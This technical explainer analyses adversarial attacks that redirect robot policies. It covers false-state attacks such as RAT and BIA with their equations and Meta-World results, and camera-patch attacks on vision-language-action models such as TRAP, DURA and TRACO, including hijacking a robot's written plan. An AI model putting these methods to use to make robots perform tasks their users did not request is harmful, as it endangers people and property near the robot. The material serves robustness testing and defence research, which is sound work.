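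Here is one pair with invented numbers. In clip A the arm's hand pushes the handle a little towards the frame. In clip B the hand hovers in the air. The untrained reward model happens to give A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, so the probability that the attacker prefers A is

exp(1.2) / (exp(1.2) + exp(0.4)) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) ≈ 0.69

The attacker prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the attacker had chosen B, the loss would have been −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17. Training lowers the loss by raising A's score and lowering B's. If the scores become 1.5 and 0.1, the probability rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. After thousands of pairs, the model should give high scores to movements that bring the handle towards the frame, including movements that no one has labelled.

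If the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to r̂ at every step does not change these probabilities. The comparisons therefore show which behaviour is better, but not whether any of it is good enough. A tester still needs a separate success condition, such as the window being within a centimetre of closed.

Bai and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true one over time for opening and closing a drawer and for turning a tap on and off. The curves follow each other well. They normalised both rewards, which is reasonable because the comparisons don't determine the learned reward's zero point.

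In the tests with measured success rates, however, a scripted teacher supplied the labels instead of a person, up to 9,000 of them per task. This program computes the true reward of both clips and prefers the one with the higher reward. A person who took five seconds over each pair would need twelve and a half hours to supply 9,000 labels. A determined attacker could do this, but people, unlike the program, get tired and contradict themselves. Bai and colleagues found that RAT does better with more labels, so an attacker who spends only an afternoon labelling should expect lower success rates than the published ones.

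The scripted teacher also requires somebody to have already written a reward formula for every task in these tests. The tests show how well RAT recovers goals of that kind, but they are weaker evidence about goals that no formula captures, which are the reason for using preferences.

### An intention policy, and an adversary that imposes it

The attacker then trains a new policy on the learned reward, giving it direct control of the arm. Bai and colleagues call this the intention policy. The attacker uses it as an example of what the victim should do in every state, and never deploys it on the victim's robot.

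A second network, the adversary, learns to choose false states that make the victim act like the intention policy. To train it, RAT needs a measure of how far apart two policies are in a given state. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over actions, this is

D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose that in some state the intention policy moves towards the frame with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The victim, which was trained to open windows, does the reverse with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence of the victim from the intention policy is

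0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.15

When the adversary finds a false state in which the victim moves towards the frame with probability 0.6, the divergence falls to about 0.10. Swapping P and Q in the first calculation gives 1.36, so their order matters.

A real arm has a continuous range of possible movements, and its policy usually outputs a bell curve over them, with a mean and a spread. If the two curves being compared have the same spread σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Doubling the victim's distance from the intended movement therefore quadruples the divergence.

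The adversary's training loss is an average over states that RAT has stored from earlier runs:

L(ν) = average over s of h(s) × D( π(·|ν(s)) ‖ π_int(·|s) )

Here π is the victim, ν the adversary and π_int the intention policy. The remaining factor, h(s), is a third network called the weighting function.

The weighting function is needed because some mistakes matter much more than others. When the arm's hand is far from the window, drifting left or right makes little difference, but at the handle, moving the wrong way opens the window. A change to the adversary might lower the divergence by 0.3 far from the window and raise it by 0.2 at the handle. With both weights set to 1, the sum falls by 0.1, which looks like an improvement. With a weight of 0.5 far from the window and 1.5 at the handle, the sum rises by 0.15, so training does not keep the change.

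RAT learns these weights by solving two nested problems. In the inner problem, it trains the adversary to reduce its weighted loss. In the outer problem, it adjusts the weighting function so that an adversary trained with the new weights makes the attacked victim earn more of the learned reward. The outer problem makes the loss account for the consequences of actions, when it would otherwise only compare the victim and the intention policy one state at a time. This matters because matching actions state by state can work badly, as the low scores of the step-by-step attack on four of the five tasks in the table suggest.

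If RAT's intention policy practised alone, it would miss some of the states that an attacked victim reaches, because it would see only those that arise when a window is closed competently. Bai and colleagues therefore collect their training runs with a combination of the intention policy and the attacked victim.

The disadvantage of splitting the attack in this way is that the intention policy can use any movement the arm can make, but the attack budget limits which movements the adversary can produce. If the intended movement is unavailable, the adversary aims for the nearest one, which isn't always the most useful. For example, the adversary may be unable to make the victim push the handle from where its hand is, but able to make it lift the hand and come round from the other side. SA-RL can discover that detour because its adversary earns reward for any route to a closed window. RAT can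 discover it only to the extent that the weights and the shared training runs make up for the fixed example.

The adversary's loss also explains why Yamabe and colleagues class RAT as a white-box attack. Computing the divergence requires the victim's action probabilities, and reducing it efficiently requires knowing how those probabilities respond to small changes in the input, which RAT works out from the victim's parameters. They also object that RAT runs three separate optimisation procedures and needs a lot of computation as a result. Their own attack copies demonstrations and needs less access. Developers testing their own robot already have white-box access, but a high success rate with RAT measures what someone with the weights could do, and is little evidence of what a stranger who only sees the robot at work could do.

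### Two theorems about convergence

Bai and colleagues prove one convergence theorem for the outer problem and one for the inner problem. Both assume that the functions involved are smooth, their gradients are bounded and the learning rates are suitably small. (A gradient is the list of slopes that determines which way training adjusts each parameter.) Under these conditions the gradients shrink towards zero as training continues, so the weighting function and the adversary settle instead of continually changing in response to each other.

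A zero gradient means only that no small adjustment improves the adversary. The adversary may be the best possible one, a mediocre one at a local optimum that training can't leave, or one on a plateau. For example, if a victim ignores its observations and always repeats the same movement, the attack has no effect because no false state changes what the victim does. The adversary's gradient is therefore zero from the start, and its part of the theorem holds trivially.

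The theorems also don't cover the steps before the adversary. The reward model may not match what the attacker wants, and the intention policy may be bad at closing windows. In either case the adversary can still converge, but to the wrong behaviour. A tester whose RAT attack fails therefore can't cite the theorems as evidence that the victim is robust. The tester should first check whether the intention policy completes the task when it controls the arm itself. If it doesn't, the attack hasn't tested the victim's robustness.

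### Results on the simulated arm

Bai and colleagues tested RAT on Meta-World in two scenarios. In the first, the victim is a robot arm that has learned to move an object to one place, and the adversary tries to make it move the object somewhere else. In the second, the adversary tries to make the arm do the opposite of its trained task, which is to lock a door, open a drawer, open a window or turn on a tap.

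In the first design, the victim can use most of what it has learned to take an object to the wrong place, since it already reaches and moves the object. The adversary mainly has to shift the destination, and if the victim reads coordinates, a consistent error in a few of them may be enough. In the second design, where the victim has to do the opposite task, the arm must approach the handle from the other side and push the other way, so more of its movements have to change. Success in the second design is therefore stronger evidence of control. It is also unlikely to result from the arm just flailing, since that will rarely unlock a door.

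Bai and colleagues compared RAT with SA-RL, PA-AD and random noise, and conclude that RAT is better than existing attacks at producing specific behaviours. This conclusion holds less well when the competing attack receives the true reward for the adversary's task. On window closing, SA-RL with the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of trials and RAT in 72.5%. This is consistent with later measurements by Yamabe and colleagues, in which SA-RL earned 99% of the reward earned by an arm trained to close windows.

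SA-RL with the true reward gets an exact number at every step, whereas RAT gets only a few thousand answers to the question "which of these two is better?" This difference is a fair defence of RAT as a method, but a tester who relied on RAT alone could underestimate how vulnerable a robot is. With only RAT, the tester would have reported that the window arm resists more than a quarter of attempts, when an attack without access to the arm's parameters succeeds nearly every time. If the target behaviour can be written as a reward, the tester should also run SA-RL and report the higher success rate for each task.

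Zhang and colleagues had already found the same problem when testing defences. SA-RL reduced the reward of robustly trained agents more than weaker attacks had, so the weaker attacks had made those agents look safer than they were.

Bai and colleagues tested the parts of RAT by removing them one at a time and comparing average success on four Meta-World tasks, with five training runs for each. The intention policy was crucial. Without it, the adversary has no example action to aim for in each state and has to learn from the reward alone which false states are useful. The weighting function raised the success rate that RAT eventually reached, and the combined policy for collecting training runs also helped. It makes sense that the intention policy mattered most, since the other two parts only refine how the adversary copies it.

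A larger attack budget improved every attack that Bai and colleagues tested, so a success rate at a single budget is hard to interpret. Plotting the success rate over several budgets shows how large the sensor errors must be for the adversary to gain control. An engineer can then compare that size with the errors that a real intruder could introduce unnoticed. Bai and colleagues also used RAT's adversary to train more robust victims.

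### The Decision Transformer test

To show that RAT also works on another kind of agent, Bai and colleagues attacked Decision Transformers that control two MuJoCo bodies, the cheetah and the walker. The victims came from the official Decision Transformer implementation and were trained on D4RL, a public collection of logged runs.

Under attack, the cheetah ran backwards and the walker balanced on one leg. The project page also has videos of the cheetah lifting a leg and holding a 90-degree push-up, and of the walker doing a one-legged dance. None of the victims had been trained to do these things. Bai and colleagues take the results as evidence of a "significant vulnerability of embodied agents".

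Running backwards is the weakest evidence for this claim, because the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the attacker chose it or merely minimised the reward. The cheetah's reward is mostly forward speed, so an attacker who simply wants the lowest reward will also try to make it run backwards. SA-RL did this to a HalfCheetah four years before RAT appeared at a conference, without a target behaviour and against a different kind of policy.

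Balancing on one leg is stronger evidence of adversarial control. A walker can lose its reward by falling over, standing still or shuffling backwards, and none of these requires balance. To make it stand on one foot, an adversary must continually correct its movements to keep it upright and stop it from walking. The dance and the push-up are similarly specific.

The paper's main text and project page show these behaviours in pictures and videos but do not report success rates. A picture of the walker on one foot is weak evidence that it can balance, because a walking body stands on one foot during every stride. A video is better evidence, but it may show the best of many attempts, so viewers cannot tell how often the walker balances or how long it usually stays up.

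This would not be difficult to measure, because the simulator records which foot touches the ground and how high the body is. The success condition could be "only the left foot on the ground, body upright, for five seconds". The tester would run the same walker from many starting positions and count how often it meets this condition under the attack being tested, with no attack, under random noise of the same size, and under an SA-RL attack that minimises reward. If the success rate is high under the tested attack and close to zero in the other three cases, the adversary has controlled the behaviour.

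It is also unclear whether a Decision Transformer's memory of recent observations helps the adversary or the victim. Zhang and colleagues found that a policy with memory could be more robust than one that reacts only to the current observation, but they tested a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning, not a transformer trained on logs. The videos cannot settle the question without success rates for a Decision Transformer and a memoryless policy on the same body.

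Sound measurements show that other sequence models are vulnerable to attacks that aim only to make the robot fail. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* covers five methods of learning from demonstrations, one of which uses a transformer. White-box attacks cut average task success by at least 65% for every method and task. Perturbations computed on one model and used on another cut success by up to 88%, 99% and 100% on three tasks.

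The Decision Transformer test therefore supports only a narrower claim than the one about embodied agents in general: an adversary with the victim's parameters can, at least sometimes, make two simulated bodies do specific things they were not trained to do. For each body, the policy receives about 18 numbers describing the joints and movement, with no camera images or instructions. The adversary is allowed to falsify all of these numbers at every time step. An attacker would face different obstacles and have different opportunities with a robot that views a cluttered table through a camera and follows a one-sentence instruction.

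## Steering a policy from demonstrations without seeing inside it

RAT needs the victim's parameters and thousands of comparisons between clips. Yamabe and colleagues' Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA) needs neither. The adversary supplies a few recordings of the behaviour they want, and a neural network learns to choose false states that make the victim behave as in the recordings. In one version, the adversary doesn't see the victim's actions.

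### Imitation learning and the discriminator

Imitation learning trains a policy from examples of a behaviour, without a reward from the environment. The simplest method makes the learner copy the expert's action in each recorded state. BIA builds on a different method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016. GAIL trains the learner's policy against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the learner's runs from the expert's (*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, 2018).

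In BIA, the attacked victim takes the learner's place. For each state s and action a, the discriminator outputs d(s, a), an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the victim and not from a demonstration. The adversary's network receives the reward −ln d(s, a). Suppose the adversary wants a drawer-opening arm to close the drawer. If the arm pulls the handle and the discriminator outputs 0.9, the reward is about 0.11. If the arm pushes, as in the demonstrations, and the discriminator outputs 0.2, the reward is about 1.61. As the victim's behaviour gets closer to the demonstrations, the discriminator becomes less able to tell them apart and its output approaches 0.5.

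GAIL's learner only receives a reward, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out. Image generators trained through a similar contest instead calculate how each change to the picture would affect the discriminator's output. Learning from a reward alone suits an attacker, who can collect one without knowing how the victim turned a false state into an action. The reward may not match any true reward for the task, but maximising it pushes the learner to visit the expert's states and take the expert's actions about as often as the expert does.

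Training alternates between the two networks. The adversary's network feeds the victim false states for a batch of steps, as in SA-RL. The discriminator then trains on these steps and the demonstrations, and the adversary's network trains on the rewards.

### Moving the victim into the environment

Ordinary imitation learning adjusts the learner's own parameters, but an attacker can't adjust the victim's. The attacker can only change the adversary ν, and wants the composite policy π∘ν to resemble a target policy π_tgt. Calculating how a change in ν alters the victim's actions would require the parameters of the victim's policy π. Theorem 5.1 of Yamabe and colleagues removes the need for this calculation.

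The theorem applies to any measure of the distance D between two policies that can be written as the best score a discriminator can reach:

D(π∘ν, π_tgt) = max over d of { E under π∘ν [ g(d(s, a, s′)) ] − E under π_tgt [ f(d(s, a, s′)) ] }

Here E is the expected discounted sum over a run, g is a concave function and f a convex one. For GAIL, g(d) = ln d and f(d) = −ln(1 − d). Only the first term depends on the adversary. Let d* be the best discriminator. The theorem defines a new MDP whose actions are the false states ŝ, with these transitions and rewards:

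p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = the average of −g(d*(s, a, s′)) over the actions the victim may have taken, if ŝ is in B(s), and a large negative constant otherwise

It then states that the adversary who minimises the distance is the one who earns the most reward in the new MDP:

argmin over ν of D(π∘ν, π_tgt) = argmax over ν of E[ Σₜ γᵗ R̂(sₜ, ŝₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The victim's policy π now appears only in the new transition probabilities, where it is multiplied by the probabilities that describe the world's physics. Suppose a certain false state makes the victim choose to lower its hand with probability 0.9, and the motors carry out that command 95% of the time. By running the victim many times, the adversary can observe that this false state makes the hand go down in about 86% of attempts. The adversary doesn't need to know how much of that figure comes from the policy and how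 much from the motors, just as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to know the equations of friction.

Zhang and colleagues had already merged the victim and the environment in this way for an adversary who minimises reward. Yamabe and colleagues extend the proof to any reward the adversary chooses, then use the discriminator's output as that reward.

The best discriminator in the equality depends on how the victim is currently behaving. If the adversary succeeds completely, that discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything. Every permitted false state then earns the same reward, so the reward no longer favours a successful adversary over a bad one. The theorem justifies the adversary's half of the training, in which any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can improve ν against the current discriminator. It doesn't reduce the attack to a reinforcement-learning problem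 with one fixed reward, or guarantee that training the two networks against each other converges. Yamabe and colleagues found that the attack performs much worse if one network learns too fast for the other.

The theorem also assumes that the victim's action depends only on its current observation, which isn't true of a Decision Transformer. McMahan and colleagues show, for their own closely related MDP, that if the victim remembers a limited number of steps, adding those steps to the state solves the problem.

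### Ten tasks on the simulated arm

Yamabe and colleagues tested BIA in the same way as SA-RL and PA-AD, on five pairs of opposite Meta-World tasks. The attack budget was again ε = 0.3 standard deviations for each of the 39 numbers in the state. The demonstrations were 20 episodes from a policy fully trained on the adversary's task.

The table gives the average total reward on the adversary's task and the share of 50 trials in which the arm completed it. The "step by step" attack searches separately in each state for the best false state.

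| Adversary's task | Reward of an arm trained for it | Reward, BIA black-box | Reward, BIA no-box | Success, BIA black-box | Success, BIA no-box | Success, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a window | 4,543 | 3,962 | 4,036 | 72% | 74% | 8% |
| Open a window | 4,508 | 566 | 557 | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| Close a drawer | 4,868 | 4,760 | 4,626 | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Open a drawer | 4,713 | 1,556 | 1,445 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
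| Turn a tap off | 4,754 | 3,316 | 3,041 | 68% | 60% | 0% |
| Turn a tap on | 4,544 | 3,031 | 2,718 | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| Press a handle down | 4,546 | 4,631 | 4,627 | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| Pull a handle up | 4,442 | 4,268 | 4,193 | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Lock a door | 3,845 | 2,043 | 1,906 | 50% | 42% | 4% |
| Unlock a door | 4,690 | 3,336 | 3,123 | 64% | 62% | 0% |

Under the black-box attack, the drawer-opening arm earned 98% of the reward of an arm trained to close drawers. Closing a drawer is an easy case, and random noise of the same size also did it in 22% of trials, so part of this success doesn't require a well-designed attack. Locking a door is harder. There the attacked arm earned 53% of a trained arm's reward and succeeded in half the trials. Reward can also overstate success, even when measured as a share of what a trained arm earns. In the task of turning a tap on, the attacked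 arm earned two thirds of the full reward but succeeded in only 12% of trials.

The average success rates over the ten tasks were 58% for black-box BIA, 55% for no-box BIA, 58% for SA-RL, 39% for PA-AD and 11% for the step-by-step attack. The two attacks that use the victim's parameters, PA-AD and the step-by-step attack, did worst. Having the parameters can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, since the attacker can ignore them and run BIA, so the result shows only that these two white-box methods used them poorly on this arm.

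These figures come from well-tuned attacks. For BIA, Yamabe and colleagues searched over up to 30 combinations of learning rates and kept the adversary with the highest reward on the adversary's task. Training one adversary took about six hours on a high-end graphics processor, so trying all 30 would take more than a week. An attacker with only demonstrations could not rank the candidates by reward and would have to judge them by watching them.

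### How many demonstrations, and how good

In tests on opening and closing windows and drawers, cutting the demonstrations from 20 episodes to four made little difference to the attack. Only the two closing tasks are informative, because the attack hardly worked on the opening tasks even with 20 episodes. With one episode the attack was less effective, probably because the arm starts from different positions and one recording covers only one of them. Yamabe and colleagues expect that less predictable environments would require more demonstrations.

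Yamabe and colleagues say that an adversary can prepare demonstrations just by performing the behaviour several times. Their experiments don't test this, because all the demonstrations came from a trained policy, and training it required a written reward. A person guiding a similar arm by hand would be slower and less consistent.

Worse demonstrations usually weaken the attack, though not always in proportion. When the demonstrating policy scored 3,389 for closing a window instead of 4,543, the attacked arm scored 3,298 instead of 3,962, so it matched the worse demonstration more closely. An adversary may therefore benefit from demonstrating a clumsy version of the task that is closer to what the victim already does.

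Copying a demonstration can also make the attack less effective. In a MuJoCo test, the victims had learned to run at a moderate pace, and the adversary tried to make them run fast. BIA raised the Ant's reward from 3,027 to 4,423, while SA-RL, which used the written reward, reached 4,681. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that BIA upset the gait of bodies that were already running well by continuing to correct movements that differed from the demonstration. On another body, Hopper, BIA did slightly better than SA-RL. In all these cases the attack increased the victim's reward.

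### Black-box and no-box access

The discriminator compares state-action pairs under black-box access and consecutive states under no-box access, so no-box demonstrations don't need to include actions.

The attack worked almost as well without access to the actions. The no-box reward was lower on nine of the ten tasks, but never by much more than a tenth, and the success rates differ by at most four trials in 50. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to Meta-World's deterministic transitions, which let the discriminator infer a movement from the hand's positions before and after it. On a real robot with slipping wheels or a loose joint, the next state reveals less about the command, so the gap may be wider.

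### Why matching each step separately does worse

The step-by-step attack has access to the victim's parameters and the target policy itself, not just recordings of that policy. Even so, it reached a 20% success rate on only one of the adversary's tasks, closing a drawer.

One reason is that a good false state often doesn't exist within the budget. Yamabe and colleagues found that, in several states along a run, the search still left a large gap between the victim's action and the target policy's. The attack then induces the closest action it can find, regardless of where that action leads. Suppose one false state leaves a gap of 0.2 now but takes the arm to a position where the smallest possible gap is 1.0. Another leaves a gap of 0.4 now and 0.1 afterwards. The step-by-step attack picks the first, for a total of 1.2. An adversary trained on the sum of rewards over time can learn to pick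 the second, for a total of 0.5.

A larger budget helped in most tasks, but in some the attack scored lower than BIA did at ε = 0.3, even when the attack could change each reported number by up to ten standard deviations.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the step-by-step attack. Its search starts next to the true state and takes 30 steps, each a thirtieth of the budget long, so it can reach the edge of the permitted range only if nearly all the steps go in the same direction. A more thorough search might find better false states, though the attack still wouldn't plan ahead.

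### Why some behaviours resist

Opening drawers and locking doors also resisted attack. As with opening windows, Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the target policy's states and actions being too far from the victim's own.

A policy that has learned to close drawers moves to the drawer and pushes. To open one, the arm must grasp the handle and pull, and an adversary can make the victim pull only if it already does so in some state within the budget. The step-by-step attack got no better at opening drawers with larger budgets. At ten standard deviations the adversary could report almost any state, so either the arm hardly ever pulls or the search missed the states in which it does.

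Behaviour within a single task also fits this explanation. With small budgets, some attempts to close a window or drawer succeeded fully and others failed completely, depending on where the arm started. Yamabe and colleagues suspect that the starting positions that led to failure require actions the victim rarely takes.

You can't tell from the tasks' names which ones are far apart. Pulling a handle up and pressing it down sound like opposites, as do opening and closing a drawer, but BIA succeeded in every trial with the handle and in none with the drawer. A tester who has the parameters can measure the distance directly. For each state in the demonstrations, they search for the permitted false state that brings the victim's action closest to the demonstrated one, and record the remaining gap. Large gaps at decisive moments, such as when the hand reaches the handle, suggest that the behaviour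 will be hard to impose at that budget.

### Victims that receive images

In an appendix, Yamabe and colleagues report a clear limit of their attack. They used MiniGrid, a simulated maze in which an agent walks to a goal. They had deliberately trained the victims to do only moderately well, and the adversary wanted them to score as high as possible, close to 1. These are the scores on an 8 × 8 grid:

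| What the victim receives | No attack | BIA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Colour image | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

When the agent observed images, the adversary could change each colour value by up to 3 levels out of 255. BIA and SA-RL achieved little in this setting because they have to search pixel by pixel, which Sun and colleagues designed PA-AD to avoid. Yamabe and colleagues leave black-box attacks of this kind on image-based agents to future work.

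PA-AD's score of 0.92 shows that the image-based victim was easy to steer within the same budget. BIA failed because its search was too hard, so its failure is not evidence that the victim was robust. A better search method could remove this obstacle without any change to the robot.

### When the weights are secret

An attacker can run SA-RL and BIA, the most successful attacks on the simulated arm, without access to the victim's weights. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not a good reason to leave behaviour-targeted attacks out of a test plan, though it does stop an attacker from running RAT, PA-AD or the step-by-step attack directly on the victim.

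Even with no-box access, an attacker needs a working copy of the victim to practise these attacks on, so the tester should find out whether an outsider could obtain one.

An attacker without a working copy of the policy may still be able to do some damage. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no practice on the victim. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe operation and a similar environment to practise in. From these, they train a model that predicts the next state, a substitute for the victim's policy, and a score for how much a state differs from those in the safe recordings. During the attack, they compute the false state that would lead the substitute into a high-scoring state, and send it to the real victim.

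In a driving simulator, this raised the time the car spent over the speed limit from almost nothing to about 12 time steps per episode, while its reward fell by less than 4%. Recordings of a different policy doing the same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim. The attack drove a small wheeled robot off its track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 20 runs without an attack. In the robot test, the attacker altered a 128-number compressed version of the camera image inside the robot's software. This avoids searching over pixels, but assumes the attacker can get into the software.

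Fan and colleagues' results show that recordings released for other researchers can also help an attacker. But they aimed to cause any breach of a safety limit rather than a particular behaviour, so their results don't show that an attacker can impose a chosen task on a victim they have never run.

For a robot that reads coordinates or joint angles, the tester can run BIA with the weights hidden, and SA-RL too if the target behaviour has a written reward. SA-RL is a useful check on victims that developers have trained to resist attacks, because BIA's training sometimes collapses against them. For a robot that relies on a camera, a failed black-box attack is weak evidence of safety, and the tester should ask the developer for the weights and run a white-box attack as well. An outsider may not need those weights, since perturbations can carry over between policies, as in *How Vulnerable Is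 My Learned Policy?*

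## Redirecting an instruction-following robot through its camera

An adversary who has a VLA's weights can calculate how each pixel of the camera image affects the robot's next movement, and so doesn't have to search pixel by pixel, which is what stopped BIA and SA-RL in the maze. The adversary still needs a target output for each image. The first attacks on VLAs targeted a fixed movement or no particular movement, and they only made the robots fail. By October 2026, researchers were taking the target from the VLA itself and getting robots to complete a different task.

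### Holding a movement at zero

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenVLA, an open-source VLA that controls an arm with seven numbers per step. Three set the hand's movement, three set its rotation and one opens or closes the gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement and rotation into 256 bins and picks a bin much as a language model picks its next word. In targeted action matching, the adversary chooses a value for one or more of the seven numbers, then optimises an adversarial patch (an image region designed to change a model's output when it is in view) so that OpenVLA picks the chosen value in as many recorded images as possible.

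The adversary's chosen value in the main tests was zero. With a patch meant to stop all movement along one axis, OpenVLA failed 99.5% of its trials on average across four LIBERO suites, compared with 23.5% without a patch and 28.3% with a random-noise patch. An arm that can't move along one axis can do very little, so this failure rate reflects what the task needs more than the adversary's control. When the target was zero rotation about one axis, the failure rate was only 67.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that many tasks don't need that rotation. If so, the arm could behave exactly as the adversary wanted and still complete the task.

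Attacks that aim only to make the robot fail can work with much less information. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, computed patches using only the parameters of the parts that encode the image and the instruction. These patches disrupt the link between the two, whatever robot the model controls. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, optimised a patch on the first 40 images of a run and left it in place for the rest. OpenVLA then failed in 72% to 90% of trials, depending on the suite. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, replaced the flat patch with a ball whose surface texture they had optimised, which reduced the average success of two VLAs by between 31.2% and 39.9%.

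None of these attacks requires the adversary to know what the robot should do instead. To make the robot do another task, the adversary needs a different target movement for nearly every image, because the right movement depends on where the robot's hand and the objects are.

### Steering the robot's written plan

Some VLAs output a plan before they move. InstructVLA writes a short subtask in words, GraspVLA draws a box around the object it is about to grasp, and MolmoAct traces a path for the hand across the camera image. Developers add this step, called chain-of-thought reasoning, to help robots with unfamiliar tasks and to let people see what a robot is about to do. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether an adversary could control the robot through its plan.

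They first tested how much the plan affects the robot's movements. In simulation, they had each model produce a plan for one task, then swapped in the instruction for another task before the model chose its movements. GraspVLA completed the planned task in 94.2% of trials, its normal success rate, and never completed the task in the new instruction. In MolmoAct and InstructVLA, the plan and the instruction had roughly equal influence.

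TRAP, the attack that Huang, Zhu and colleagues built on this result, optimises a patch against two targets. To get them, the adversary runs the same VLA without a patch, gives it the instruction for the adversary's task, and records its plans and movements. The patch then has to produce similar outputs while the robot receives the user's instruction:

loss = −ln P(recorded plan | image with patch, user's instruction) + λ × (mismatch with the recorded movements)

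The number λ sets how much the movements count relative to the plan. The full loss also has terms that make the patch less conspicuous, but the simulated tests did not use them.

Each test used a pair of tasks, such as picking up an orange and picking up a Coke can. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the adversary reaches their stated goal, which here meant that the robot completed the adversary's task. The SimplerEnv scenes contained at least one object that neither instruction mentioned, so that a robot grabbing things at random would often get the wrong one.

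| What the patch targets | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Movements only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Plan only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% | 40.9% |
| Plan and movements (TRAP) | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% | 52.5% |

The patches worked almost as well on object layouts that the adversary had not used to compute them, with an average ASR of 51.6%.

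Testers can't rely on the plan alone to tell what the robot will do. When the patch targeted only InstructVLA's plan, the model generated the adversary's subtask, but the robot often just repeated one movement. A monitor that read only the plans would have reported a successful attack even when the robot was making no progress.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues also varied the size of the patch. When it covered about 1.9% of the image, MolmoAct mostly did what the user asked. At about 2.6% the robot barely moved, and with larger patches it increasingly did the adversary's task. In a test that counts only failures, the 2.6% patch would look like a completely successful attack.

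### DURA and the meaning of a high success rate

Most of these patches look like coloured static, and computing them requires the victim's parameters. *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes DURA, an attack from August 2026 whose patches don't look like static and can be made without those parameters. DURA starts from an ordinary picture, adds noise to it and uses an image generator to remove the noise in small steps. At each step, it also shifts the picture slightly towards one that makes the robot output the target movements. DURA calculates this shift from the victim's parameters if it has white-box access. With only black-box access, it tries many variants and compares the movements the victim outputs for each.

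DURA's black-box results look better than TRAP's white-box ones, but its ASR counts every trial in which the robot failed its own task, whether or not it completed a task of the adversary's choosing. In LIBERO, DURA reports an ASR against OpenVLA of 86.0% with patches computed on simulated images and 79.3% with patches computed on images of real robots. Against another VLA, π₀-FAST, it reports 100%. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of trials with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the same place, so a good part of the 86.0% doesn't depend on the attack.

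A better measure of DURA's control is the share of time steps in which the robot made the target movement, here staying still. OpenVLA stayed still in 25.0% of steps without a patch, 67.3% under the black-box attack and 82.0% under the white-box attack. This is evidence that the attack can induce a chosen action, though it would be stronger if the baseline were the ordinary picture instead of no patch. Staying still is also easy to induce, as MolmoAct's response to the medium-sized patch suggests.

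Black-box search is much easier when the adversary wants the same output for every image. Even so, DURA's default budget is about 205,000 queries per patch. To redirect the robot to another task by black-box search, the adversary would need the right output for each image, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* doesn't report an attempt to do this.

### Rebuilding the targets as the robot moves

TRAP's targets come from recorded runs, so they no longer suit the robot's position once it leaves the recorded path. Suppose the user asks a kitchen robot to put a cup in the sink, and the adversary wants the cup in the bin. In the recorded run, the hand is directly above the cup at step 20 and the next movement is down. Under attack, small errors have left the hand 5 cm to the left by step 20. Even if the attack succeeds in making the robot move down, the gripper misses the cup.

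*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example of this problem. In one scene, three perturbations optimised on recorded images matched the recorded movements more closely than a fourth did, which came from the paper's own method, TRACO. When the robot ran, only the TRACO perturbation succeeded.

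TRACO looks for a single perturbation δ that stays the same throughout a run and works from many starting layouts. Its goal is to maximise the number of redirected runs:

maximise over δ: Σₑ Tₑ(δ)

Here Tₑ(δ) is 1 if the robot, starting from layout e with the user's instruction and the perturbed image, completes the adversary's task. Otherwise it is 0. This count is a poor guide for adjusting δ, because a tiny change usually doesn't turn a failed run into a successful one. So TRACO reduces a mismatch at individual states instead:

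ℓᵢ(δ) = mismatch between π(oᵢ with δ, user's instruction) and π(oᵢ without δ, adversary's instruction)

The image oᵢ comes from a state that the robot reached under attack. The second term is what the same VLA would do from that state, given the adversary's instruction and a clean image. If the hand is 5 cm too far left, the model would probably output a move right and then down. After adjusting δ, the adversary runs the robot again, collects the states it now reaches, and uses the model to compute new targets for them.

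The idea comes from DAgger, an older method for training robots that asks an expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. DAgger keeps the expert's answers from every earlier round, but keeping old targets made TRACO worse. In one comparison, the attack success rate on layouts used to build the attack was 58.4% with targets from the current round alone and 36.4% with older ones mixed in. A DAgger learner can learn to act well in every state it has visited, but one small perturbation has little capacity, and the old states may never recur.

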